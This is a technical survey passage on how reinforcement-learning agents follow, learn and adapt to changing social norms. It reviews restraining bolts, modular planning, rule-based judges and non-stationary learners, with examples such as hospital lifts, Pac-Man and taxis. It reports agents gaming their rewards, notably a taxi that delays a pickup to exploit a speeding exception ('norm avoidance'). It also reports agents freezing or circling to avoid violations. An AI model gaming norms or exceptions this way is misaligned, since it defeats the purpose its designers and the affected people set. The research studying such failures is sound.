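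Rewarding compliance causes problems when norms are conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example "if pedestrians are present at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop". In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so a car would earn the reward whenever no pedestrians are present. It might then drive around collecting rewards and never reach its destination.

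Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that sometimes no size of reward works. In their example, a merchant earns 50 for gathering a resource and 100 for delivering it to market, and a norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant also earns *r* for every step without a violation. With a discount factor of 0.9, *r* must be above about 103 to stop the merchant from cutting wood. But once *r* is above about 60, the merchant does better by lingering among bandits and collecting *r* at every step than by finishing the trip.

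Neufeld and colleagues solve this by punishing violations. They turn the norm "if β, do α" into a formula that becomes true when β holds and α does not, and penalize the agent when that happens. No penalty applies while β is false, so the merchant gains nothing by stalling. Exceptions get a reward that cancels the penalty. For example, if the merchant may cut wood when it has none, cutting the first piece brings −100 for the violation and +100 for the exception. A separate penalty can enforce what the merchant must do after breaking another norm, such as handing over the goods if bandits attack in a forbidden area.

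Neufeld and colleagues set these penalties by trial and error, and the agent needed retraining whenever the norms changed. The next version came from Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent learns one estimate of its future task reward and a separate estimate of its future violations of each norm, and then picks the action with the highest value of:

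expected task reward − Σᵢ rᵢ × expected violations of norm *i*

The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm finds the smallest penalties rᵢ that enforce the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the best policy then violates the top norm as little as possible, the second norm as little as the first allows, and so on.

In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market passed through at least one dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided a second, although the route through the second offered more resources. The algorithm set the penalty for missing the sunset deadline at 15.5 and the penalty for entering a dangerous area at 57.5, even though the sunset norm ranked higher, presumably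 because the merchant already earns money at the market. The penalties therefore don't measure how much each norm matters.

Another test changed the norms while the agent was running. Cutting wood was forbidden at first, but after 15 steps an exception allowed it for a merchant with no wood. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second under the exception, and then obeyed the ban again. The agent needed no retraining, because the designer can switch a norm on or off by adding its separate estimate to the sum or leaving it out. At most, the designer has to repeat the last part of the search for penalties, which takes less computation than the rest.

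So these norms can change after training only if the agent has already learned to estimate future violations of the norm and receives a signal that the norm has changed. Neufeld and colleagues supplied this signal as part of the set-up, but an agent facing a change of custom would have to infer it from people's behaviour. They also proved their results only for fixed norms. An estimate of future violations assumes that the agent will behave in a certain way later, which may no longer be true after the norm changes.

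The method also takes a lot of time and memory. It still multiplies the number of physical states by the number of states in every automaton, and finding the penalties for just two norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

The follow-up paper *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the table of states with a neural network that takes the state of each automaton as extra inputs. Twenty automata with two states each would add only 40 inputs, although the network still has to learn how the norms interact. In Pac-Man, agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while agents with a norm against eating ghosts ate fewer than 0.01. Following the norm lowered scores by a little over 40%, since eating ghosts earns points.

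Conflicting norms were harder to follow. When another norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, an agent trained with one learning algorithm broke that norm in under 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average, close to the minimum of one. An agent trained with a different algorithm and the same penalties broke it in 41% of games. No test used more than three norms, so it remains unclear how well the approach would work with 20.

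In this version, a designer also can't switch off a norm by dropping its estimate, because the network learns from a single reward that combines the game score with all the penalties. Each agent in the experiments had a fixed set of norms. Finding new penalties also takes a long search. Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five policies for each combination. Their longest training runs took about five hours per policy, and at that rate the search would take about 2,500 hours on a single core for each set of norms.

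### A norm nobody listed

None of these methods helps with an unlisted norm, such as the one against blocking the corridor. The product MDP has no automaton for that norm, and the robot may not record whether it is blocking the corridor. Adding a spare variable for "some other norm" would not help, because the planner would have no model of what activates that norm or which actions violate it.

A designer might try to include every possible norm in advance. Suppose the robot can detect ten yes/no facts about its situation. These facts combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A norm could classify each combination as acceptable or unacceptable, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible norms. This count excludes norms about sequences, such as the delivery norm, and norms that depend on an eleventh fact.

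Kasenberg argues that agents should learn norms from instruction and observation because human norms are numerous and vary between cultures and over time. He and Scheutz also developed an algorithm that searches for the LTL formula that best explains observed behaviour. The algorithm could find a norm that the designer forgot, provided the formula uses only facts that the robot already records. The planner would then have to add another automaton to the product and recompute its policy. Designers can reduce this work by keeping some norms outside the state.

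## Keeping norms outside the state: modular planning and a separate judge

A hospital robot with twenty norms rarely needs all of them at once. A norm about sharing lifts matters at a lift door, and one about noise matters on a ward at night. Yet a product MDP covers every combination of norms in every physical state. To avoid this, a designer can have the robot plan with only the norms that apply where it is, or leave the norms to a judge, a separate program that checks each action and penalises violations.

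### Planning with the norms that apply

*A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Modular Normative MDP, in which each norm has a set of states where it applies, conditions that switch it on and off, a penalty and a priority.

The method starts with an ordinary MDP for the task, without any norms. It then goes through every possible set of norms and checks whether all the norms in the set can apply in the same state. If they can, it builds another MDP with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but a different reward:

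reward = task reward − penalties for violating the norms in the set

If two norms in the set conflict, the one with the higher priority takes precedence. A standard algorithm solves all these MDPs in advance and stores a policy for each. While running, the robot checks which norms apply in its current state, looks up the policy for that set, and takes the action the policy specifies.

The saving depends on how many norms can apply at once. If there are 20 norms and no more than two ever apply together, there are at most 211 MDPs: one without norms, 20 with a single norm and 190 with a pair. For a robot with 10,000 physical states, that means storing about 2 million values, compared with 10 billion for the product MDP. If three norms can apply at once, there are up to 1,351 MDPs, which is still manageable. But if all 20 can, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, and the saving disappears. Krishnamoorthy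 and colleagues acknowledge that their method is equivalent to the full problem in this worst case.

In 50 random trials comparing the two approaches on artificial problems, the time needed to solve the full problem grew exponentially with the number of norms, and a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory could not solve it for more than 20 norms. The modular method's time grew only polynomially as long as the number of norms that could interact was limited. Its policies earned slightly less reward than the full planner's.

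Part of the saving comes from handling simpler norms. The robot uses only its current state to decide whether a norm applies, so a norm about a sequence, such as the delivery norm, would still need extra memory in the state.

### Norms around the corner

A robot that plans with only the norms that apply now can later encounter norms it didn't plan for. In one of Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' traffic simulations, a car could choose between several highways with one-way rules. The policy it was using did not include the second highway's rule, so the car set off towards that highway, then turned back and reached its goal by the third.

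A robot could even go back and forth forever, because the policy for one state might send it to a neighbouring state where different norms apply and a different policy sends it back. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot check whether it is about to repeat the same action in the same state. If so, it switches to a policy for all the norms involved in the loop to escape.

When a norm changes, the planner only has to recompute the MDPs that include it. In the example with 20 norms and at most two at a time, that is 20 of the 211 MDPs. In *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, Krishnamoorthy (2019) calls this an important advantage and says it is unrealistic to assume that norms never change. The thesis also uses a decision tree, with data from experiments with people, to determine which norms are active in a given context.

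The 2018 experiments did not measure how long such an update takes, but the argument for a saving is sound. Someone still has to enter the change into the planner, however. The planner can handle a noise norm that applies only at night, because the designer listed the condition "at night" beforehand. If people at the hospital start to object to robots sharing lifts, the content of a norm has changed, and the planner will keep using the old penalties until someone corrects them.

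### Learning penalties from an expert

In Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' approach, the designer has to choose the penalties by hand. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) infer them from an expert's behaviour instead. They also separate the state from the context, which consists of facts that affect which norms matter but are independent of the robot's task, such as the weather or whether a guest at a party wants a drink.

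The robot learns one reward function for its task and one for each norm, all defined over physical states only. A neural network looks at the state *s* and the context *c* and gives each reward function a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the robot can then act on the weighted total:

reward in state *s* = Σₖ φₖ(*s*, *c*) Rₖ(*s*)

Here Rₖ is the reward function for norm *k* (or for the task, when *k* = 0) and φₖ is its weight.

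Suppose there are five guests, each of whom either wants a drink or doesn't, giving 2⁵ = 32 contexts. Adding the context to the state would multiply the number of states by 32. The computation needed for each learning step grows with the square of the number of states, so it would increase by a factor of 1,024. In Guo and colleagues' method, the computation is proportional to the number of reward functions. With one for each guest and one for the task, it would increase by a factor of only 6.

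Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waiter that had to cross a room to the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and not disturbing the others. In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner who stopped briefly at supply points when tired and otherwise ran past them. After learning from 500 demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the expert. The car helped the runner as often as the expert did and rarely got in the way.

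The running time grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points for three older methods, but linearly for the new method. One of the older methods was still faster at the sizes tested. It could serve five guests, but with five supply points it did not learn to tell when the runner needed help.

The method assumes that the context follows a fixed pattern over time and that the robot's actions don't affect it. The robot reacts to the context without predicting it, so it cannot head towards a guest who will probably want a drink soon. The method also assumes that the expert's behaviour shows the right norms. If guests came to find robot waiters intrusive, the old demonstrations would mislead the robot, and its list of contexts would not reveal the problem.

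### A judge with a rule book

Neufeld (2022) takes the other approach in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, using a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from rules) as a judge. The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, which can express obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and lets exceptions override general rules.

In one of Neufeld's examples, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A machine also needs definitions to apply these rules, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe". The theorem prover combines the rules with facts about the current state. If it can prove that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent gets a penalty; otherwise the penalty is zero.

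The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future penalties, as in Neufeld and colleagues' later work on restraining bolts. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty makes no difference to which policies comply best. Doubling the penalty doubles every estimate of future penalties, so their order stays the same. (The balance between penalties and task reward still matters if the designer adds the two estimates together.)

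Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, in which eating the ghost earned 200 points. The rule book required Pac-Man to be benevolent. It had no explicit ban on eating ghosts, but under further rules, eating a person was not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person.

The theorem prover could also act as a filter during play, removing forbidden actions before the agent chose one. The results over 1,000 games were:

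| Use of the theorem prover | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Filter during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter on its own prevented violations but made the agent much worse at the game, because the agent had learned to play without any norms. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there and then has to turn back. A car trained with the norm could take another route from the start. Training with penalties alone did not prevent all violations, so combining it with the filter worked best.

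In a larger maze, Neufeld replaced the table of estimates with an approximation. An agent that gave strict priority to the norms then stayed on its starting square, where it could not break any.

### A judge that weighs arguments

Neufeld's rule book has a single author, but a taxi company and the police, for example, may disagree about when a norm should apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, describes a judge that considers arguments from several parties. The judge has the role of Jiminy Cricket, who advises Pinocchio on right and wrong.

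Each party has a model that lists the arguments it considers relevant and which of them defeat which others. Suppose a taxi has stopped on a road where stopping is forbidden. The company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception to the norm. The police model contains the argument that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the company's argument, so the norm applies.

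The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats the process with whatever is left. The judge returns −1 if the norm survives and the taxi has broken it, and 0 otherwise. Processing a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds.

The agent again has separate estimates for violations and task reward. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a passenger is waiting by the road near a parking spot:

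| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi keeps driving at 50 km/h. In a more lenient version, the agent also considers actions whose expected violations exceed the minimum by no more than a tolerance set by the designer.

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi scored 77 without any violations. The best possible score without violations was 79. The taxi fell short because its state recorded the time only in blocks of five steps, and so did not show exactly when the company's exception for stopping would start to apply. In another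 layout, a taxi allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more than the strict version.

Someone still has to supply the facts, norms and arguments. Alcaraz proposes that language models could eventually contribute arguments the designers didn't think of. This would help with unforeseen exceptions, though the agent would still need training on the resulting verdicts.

### Creating the exception

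In one variant of the taxi test, the taxi lost no points for delays before it picked up a passenger. An exception also allowed it to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, when it counted as late. The trained taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could speed. It earned the highest possible score and committed no violations.

Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for getting around a norm's purpose while formally complying with it, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed to go outside. The taxi and the car that waits for an hour at a broken traffic light both follow a norm's wording but not its purpose, but the taxi does so because it benefits.

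Exceptions often serve a purpose, so removing them would not be a good solution. A tram that is late through no fault of its own may reasonably be allowed to go faster, but it should not linger at a stop in order to become late. Because the difference lies in what caused the exception, Alcaraz gives the agent further estimates, including whether its own actions made an exception more likely. The agent then avoids taking advantage of exceptions it created, almost as if doing so were a violation.

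Alcaraz compared several versions of the agent on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and the simplest version of the remedy in four. The most elaborate version got all six right. It allows the agent to use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal, as when a tram waits at a busy stop to serve more passengers. The six cases follow from Alcaraz's own definition of norm avoidance, so the results show that the remedy fits the definition but are little evidence of how it would perform on larger problems. The elaborate version also requires the designer to label the agent's goals.

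Norm avoidance is a particular risk when people revise norms, because revisions often add exceptions. If a hospital decided that robots could share a lift when they were running late, a robot might learn to travel slowly to the lift so that the exception applied.

### Restricting what the learner tries

An agent that learns from penalties has to break norms before it can learn to follow them. In a simulated supermarket, an ordinary reinforcement learner sometimes committed more than 50 violations per episode early in training, including bumping into shelves and other shoppers. Scheutz and Little (2025) avoid this in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* by limiting the actions the learner can try.

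Their learner first watches others who follow the norms. If these others all take the same action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of those as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden. Reinforcement learning then only has to choose among the permitted actions.

In one task, the agent had to find the shopping baskets, and it might have to choose an action in any of 349 positions. After 1,000 demonstrations, 278 of those positions had a single obligatory action, which left at most 71 to learn about. The agent completed the task nearly every time from the start of its training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. But this comparison leaves out the work of producing the demonstrations, which came from another reinforcement learner that Scheutz and Little had trained with penalties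 for violations.

Scheutz and Little concede that this learner, like others that only observe behaviour, can mistake a convenient habit for an obligation. They also assume that every action has its intended effect. If an action instead left the agent somewhere it had never seen a shopper, it would have no permitted action.

The method can adapt to new demonstrations, but in a familiar state they can only loosen a norm. Seeing a different action there turns an obligation into a permission, but nothing turns a permission into a prohibition. Suppose a robot has only seen people share lifts, so it treats sharing as obligatory. People then turn against sharing, and the robot sees them wait instead. It now treats both actions as permitted and picks the one with the higher task reward, which is sharing. More demonstrations of waiting would not help unless the designer deleted the old ones.

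### Editing the rule book after training

With a separate judge, changing a norm may take only one new line in the rule book, but the agent's behaviour may not change as a result. Neufeld tested this in the larger Pac-Man maze, which had a blue ghost and an orange one. The rules first protected both ghosts, and then Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue one.

An agent that had learned without norms and relied on the filter during play made full use of the permission, eating 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent that learned from penalties ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game, even though Neufeld trained it with the permission in place. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so the penalties for eating orange ghosts also taught it to avoid blue ones. After Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and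 0.020 orange ones per game. Retraining therefore works only if the agent can detect the differences that matter under the new rule, much as the hospital robot needs a sensor for trolleys.

The filter can block an action as soon as the rules forbid it, but it cannot make an agent choose an action that the agent has learned to avoid. It worked well with the new permission because that agent had never learned to leave ghosts alone.

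Alcaraz acknowledges in a footnote that people cannot feasibly change or add norms after training, because the agent has not learned what to do about them. The thesis also recommends removing the parties' models from the finished system to protect their private information, which leaves no stored norms to edit. A human operator can still switch a listed norm on or off, but only if the agent has trained with these settings as part of its state. Alcaraz tested this successfully with the speeding norm. But each listed norm has three settings (on, off, or left to the judge), so with many norms the state would grow as fast as in a product MDP.

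The agent can also keep learning from the judge after deployment. Suppose the lift robot uses Alcaraz's learning rate of 0.05, so each ride moves its estimate of violations 5% of the way towards the judge's latest verdict. If the hospital bans sharing, the robot's estimate for sharing falls from 0 to −0.05 after one ride. The estimate for waiting is still 0, so a robot that puts norms strictly first will wait from then on.

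The robot adapts much more slowly when a ban is lifted. Its estimate for sharing starts at −1, and after *n* shared rides without a violation it is −0.95ⁿ, which gets closer to 0 but never reaches it, so a strict robot would never choose to share again. A robot with a tolerance of 0.1 would need 45 of these rides to change its behaviour, and it would get them only by acting at random. Alcaraz's agents chose a random action at least 10% of the time during training. At that rate, the robot would share about one occupied lift in 20, so it would need about 900 occupied lifts to relearn that sharing is fine.

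These calculations assume that someone updates the judge on the day the norm changes. If the norm changes without an announcement, a judge with a written rule book still gives the old verdicts, and an agent that learns from them keeps learning the old norm, whatever its learning rate.

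## Forgetting old evidence: learners that track a moving reward

An agent that learns directly from passengers' reactions, without a judge, gets current evidence about a norm. But when the norm changes, most of the reactions it has already recorded become misleading. One response is to give old evidence less weight and leave the state unchanged.

### Twenty-six objections or three

The hospital robot that judges sharing by its whole record starts with 100 accepted rides. After 25 objections in a row, its average reward for sharing is zero. It starts to wait only after the 26th, when the average falls to (100 − 4 × 26)/126 ≈ −0.03.

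Now suppose the robot averages only its last 10 shared rides. After *k* objections, those 10 rides include 10 − *k* old ones and *k* new ones, so the average is:

(10 − *k* − 4*k*) / 10 = 1 − *k*/2

The average over the last 10 rides is zero after two objections and −0.5 after three, so the robot needs only 3 objections. The gap between the two methods grows with experience. After 1,000 accepted rides, a robot that averages all its rides would need 251 objections, while one that averages its last 10 would still need 3.

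Averaging the most recent data is called a sliding window. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) lists two alternatives: discounting, which keeps all the data but gives older data less weight, and restarting, which discards all the data from time to time. If each ride moves the robot's estimate 10% of the way towards the latest reward, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.05 after two objections and to −0.36 after three, so a discounting robot also switches after three. Wang and colleagues note that discounting often works better in practice when the environment drifts gradually.

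### What a short memory costs

People sometimes object by mistake, even though the norm hasn't changed. Suppose people still accept sharing, but one passenger in 20 objects because they have misremembered the rule. Sharing is worth 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 per ride on average, so the robot should continue. The table gives the chance that, at any moment, mistaken objections alone have pushed the robot's average below zero.

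| Rides in the window | Objections needed after a real revision | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.003% |

The chance of three mistaken objections in any given ten rides is only 1.2%, but the robot recalculates its average after every ride, so this will happen every few hundred rides or so. The robot would then stop sharing and might never start again, since waiting gives it no new evidence about sharing.

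A short window also makes the robot forget rare norms. Suppose it can now detect trolleys, and one lift in 50 contains a patient on a trolley. If the robot remembers only its last 10 lifts, there is an 82% chance that none of them had a trolley, so it would usually have to disturb a patient to relearn the norm for trolleys. It could instead remember the last 10 lifts with a trolley and the last 10 without. But if people then changed their minds about trolleys, it would take about 150 lifts for the robot to get the three trolley rides it needed to notice the change.

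### Measuring the change and the loss

The best window length depends on how much the reward changes. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, measure this with a variation budget, which adds up the largest change in the average reward from each time step to the next:

B = Σₜ maxₛ,ₐ |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

They use average rewards between 0 and 1. If we rescale the lift rewards so that −4 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 1, each full reversal of the norm adds 1 to the budget. A gradual change in one direction adds the same amount as a sudden one. Because the formula takes only the largest change at each step, a day on which the hospital reverses 20 norms at once also adds just 1. (Cheung and colleagues have a second budget for changes in the transition probabilities, which is zero if only norms change.)

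Dynamic regret is how much less reward the agent earns than an agent that always knows the current reward function. In the lift example, each sanctioned ride earns 4 less than waiting. The robot that averages everything therefore has a dynamic regret of 26 × 4 = 104, and the robot with a window of 10 has 12.

Ordinary regret can leave out most of the loss because it compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. The robot that averages everything earns 100 − 104 = −4 over its 126 rides. Always waiting would have earned 0, so the robot's ordinary regret is only 4.

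### A guarantee for sliding windows

Cheung and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the dynamic regret of their sliding-window learner grows no faster than the following expression, ignoring constants and logarithms:

D × (B + 1)^¼ × S^⅔ × A^½ × T^¾

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of time steps, and B the sum of the two variation budgets. D is the diameter, a bound on the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route.

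If the total amount of change, B, stays fixed, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero because T^¾ grows more slowly than T, but halving it takes 16 times as many steps. If the hospital keeps revising its norms at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to T and the guarantee no longer implies that average regret shrinks.

More states weaken the guarantee because the agent visits each state less often and needs a longer window to collect enough data. With ten times as many states, the bound on regret is about 4.6 times higher, and the agent needs about 460 times as many steps to bring the bound on average regret back to its earlier level. This is another reason to keep norms out of the state when an agent tracks a moving reward.

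The learner needs to know the variation budget to set its window. For a problem with a single state, Cheung and colleagues give the best length as A^⅓ T^⅔ / B^⅔. If the lift norm reverses 10 times in 10,000 rides, the best window is 126 rides. A robot with that window would need 26 objections to switch, far more than with a window of 10, because the formula allows for noisy rewards. In the lift example, the only noise comes from mistaken objections.

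If the budget is unknown, a second learner can try different windows and favour those that yield the most reward. Cheung and colleagues prove the same bound for this version.

### Detecting a change

A learner could also keep all its data until it notices a change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, introduced MASTER, which runs copies of an ordinary learner over periods of different lengths and restarts when either of two tests detects a change. One test checks whether rewards have fallen well below what the learner predicted, as they would when people turn against sharing. The other checks whether a recently started copy is earning more than the older estimates allowed, as it might after people accept sharing again.

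Wei and Luo give a regret bound of D × S × √(A × L × T), where L is one more than the number of changes. The learner needs to know the diameter but not how often the environment changes. With a fixed number of changes, halving the average regret takes only 4 times as many steps. They point out that learners with a fixed window, discount rate or restart period can only achieve a bound of order L^⅓ T^⅔, which is worse when changes are few.

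In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli show that MASTER's tests cannot detect a change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. A robot that took one lift a minute would need more than 2,300 years to get that far. For runs shorter than about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, MASTER's regret bound is also higher than the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

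Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, later reported an error in Wei and Luo's proof. The proof uses an unconditional probability where it needs a conditional one, and the two differ. Gerogiannis et al. know of no way to repair this and consider the bound invalid.

They also prove that, for tasks made up of T separate episodes of H steps with N abrupt changes, any learner will in some environment have a dynamic regret of at least the order of √(S × A × H³ × N × T). Some of the loss from extra states is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. Adding 20 norms with two values each would make the state space 2²⁰ times larger and multiply this minimum by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

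The paper's method, also called DARLING, matches this limit up to logarithmic factors if changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states where they happen. The table compares the guarantees for a fixed amount of change.

| Method | Growth with time | Growth with states | Extra time for ten times the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, sliding window | T^¾ | S^⅔ | about 460 times |
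| Wei and Luo, MASTER (disputed proof) | T^½ | S | 100 times |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues, DARLING | T^½ | S^½ | 10 times |

DARLING runs an ordinary learner but regularly inserts a probing episode, in which the agent picks its actions at random. It keeps a separate history of rewards for every combination of state, action and step, and restarts the learner if the average in any history shifts. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines the same elements for bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options without changing the state.

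Random probing seems a poor fit for social norms. A hospital robot would have to break norms on a schedule, sometimes in front of patients, to find out whether people still objected. But some probing is hard to avoid. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that less noisy rewards make estimation easier, but the agent must still check options that may have improved while it was not using them.

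### Restarting without forgetting everything

A restart after one revision also throws away what the robot knows about every other norm. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) introduces restarts that discard less. A partial restart changes each estimate only by as much as the true value could have moved under the variation budget. A selective restart changes only the estimates that led up to a surprising result, which seems better suited to a community that revises one norm at a time. In two artificial environments, these methods cut dynamic regret by 74% and 91% compared with a learner that restarted completely on a fixed schedule.

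Nonaka and colleagues also let the learner decide when to restart. It compares what it would earn by carrying on with what it would earn by relearning for a while and then matching its best past performance. This could go wrong after a lasting revision. If the hospital bans sharing for good, the robot can never again earn +1 per ride, so it might restart repeatedly unless it also forgets its old record.

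An agent that knows exactly which reward changed must still work out how to respond. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove that updating the value function after a single reward changes can take time almost proportional to the number of states, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about computation. Adding a new state and action is considerably easier. Changing a reward is loosely like revising a norm, and adding a state and action is loosely like settling a new case.

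Describing states by their features can remove the number of states from the bounds. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for discounting that grows with *d* instead of S when a fixed set of *d* features determines the rewards and transitions. A robot could then apply what it learned at one lift to all of them. But someone has to choose the features, and the robot could not detect a norm that depends on anything else.

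### Copies that learn from what gets rewarded

Cheung and colleagues' learner follows any change in reward, but an agent should resist some changes. For example, a company might retrain its hospital robot in a simulator that rewards only speed and where nobody objects to anything. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses what happens to learned conduct in such a case, mainly with a learner that never forgets.

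In the model, an agent faces situations in which it can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. Many copies of the agent face the same situation at once, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear.

Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy did this, they would all die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy earns a reward only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

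The copies do not know these frequencies in advance, so they learn them by counting. In each situation, the share that chooses the task is:

(α + *k*) / (α + β + *n*)

Here *n* is how often the situation has come up, *k* is how often the environment rewarded the task, and α and β set the starting point. If both are 1, half the copies choose the task at first.

Brennan and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, this share converges to the true frequency in every situation. They measure the remaining error by growth regret, which is how much more slowly the population grows than it could. Its expected value after *t* generations is approximately *c*/*t*, where *c* depends on the number of situations. In an example with 144 situations, *c* is 102, so after 20,000 generations the population falls behind by about 0.5% per generation. Unlike dynamic regret, this figure doesn't measure how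 well the agent follows a changing norm, because it assumes a fixed environment.

### Situations the agent has never met

The counting rule learns each situation separately, so experience in one does not help in another. In a new situation, half of the copies choose the task if α and β are equal, even if people would never accept it there.

Brennan and colleagues therefore consider a rule that averages over similar situations. Under this rule, an agent's willingness to choose the task can never exceed the larger of its starting value and the highest frequency the agent has experienced, however valuable the task becomes. This limit helps little if people almost always reward the task in some other situation, and the model does not explain how an agent would learn which situations are similar.

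They also trained small neural networks and tested them in situations where people never reward the task, using tasks more valuable than any in training. At the highest value tested, networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward chose the task 8% to 9% of the time, while networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions chose it 69% to 83% of the time.

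One predictive network had an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task. It chose the task 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same network without that input. A designer who adds a norm variable to the state can't assume a network will use it correctly in new situations.

### When the environment changes

Suppose people have rewarded conduct in some situation 100 times and never rewarded the task. The agent then enters an environment that always rewards the task. With α = β = 1, it takes 100 exposures to the new environment before half of the copies choose the task. But an evaluator who checks one random copy each time will more likely than not see a violation within 12 exposures. With 1,000 earlier exposures instead of 100, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 37.

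An agent that forgets old evidence is much less protected. If each exposure moves its behaviour 10% of the way towards the latest result, half the copies choose the task after at most 7 exposures, however long people trained it. Brennan and colleagues found the same pattern in their predictive networks. A network that kept training on its whole history chose the task in forbidden situations 12% of the time after 21 exposures per situation. A similar network that trained without its history did so more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 exposures.

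The same long memory becomes a problem when people really have changed their minds. After 100 accepted rides, copies of the lift robot that followed the counting rule would need 100 objections before half of them waited. A robot that averages all its rewards needs only 26, because an objection subtracts more reward than a shared ride adds. Brennan and colleagues agree that an agent should give recent evidence more weight when people's judgments can change, and they recommend continued training among people after deployment. But neither kind of memory lets an agent distinguish a revised norm from a badly designed simulator, since both produce new rewards.

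A designer can instead prohibit an action outright, which no later training can undo. This works only if people never come to accept the action. In the model, if they reward it even 5% of the time, a population with the prohibition dies out after 20 exposures on average. A very strong starting assumption, such as β = 10,000, still lets the agent learn. But after 100 exposures in which people rewarded conduct, it would take about 10,100 contrary exposures to change what most copies do.

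## Inferring the current norm: Bayesian rule learning and the Bayes-adaptive MDP

A learner that forgets old evidence also forgets the old norm. If a hospital bans robots from sharing lifts and later allows it again, a robot that learns only from its last ten rides has to learn about sharing from scratch, even if it shared lifts for months before the ban. A robot could instead keep a description of every norm that might be in force and infer from people's reactions which one applies now. It would give each norm a probability and update these probabilities, called its belief, with Bayes' rule after each reaction.

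### Norms as hidden modes

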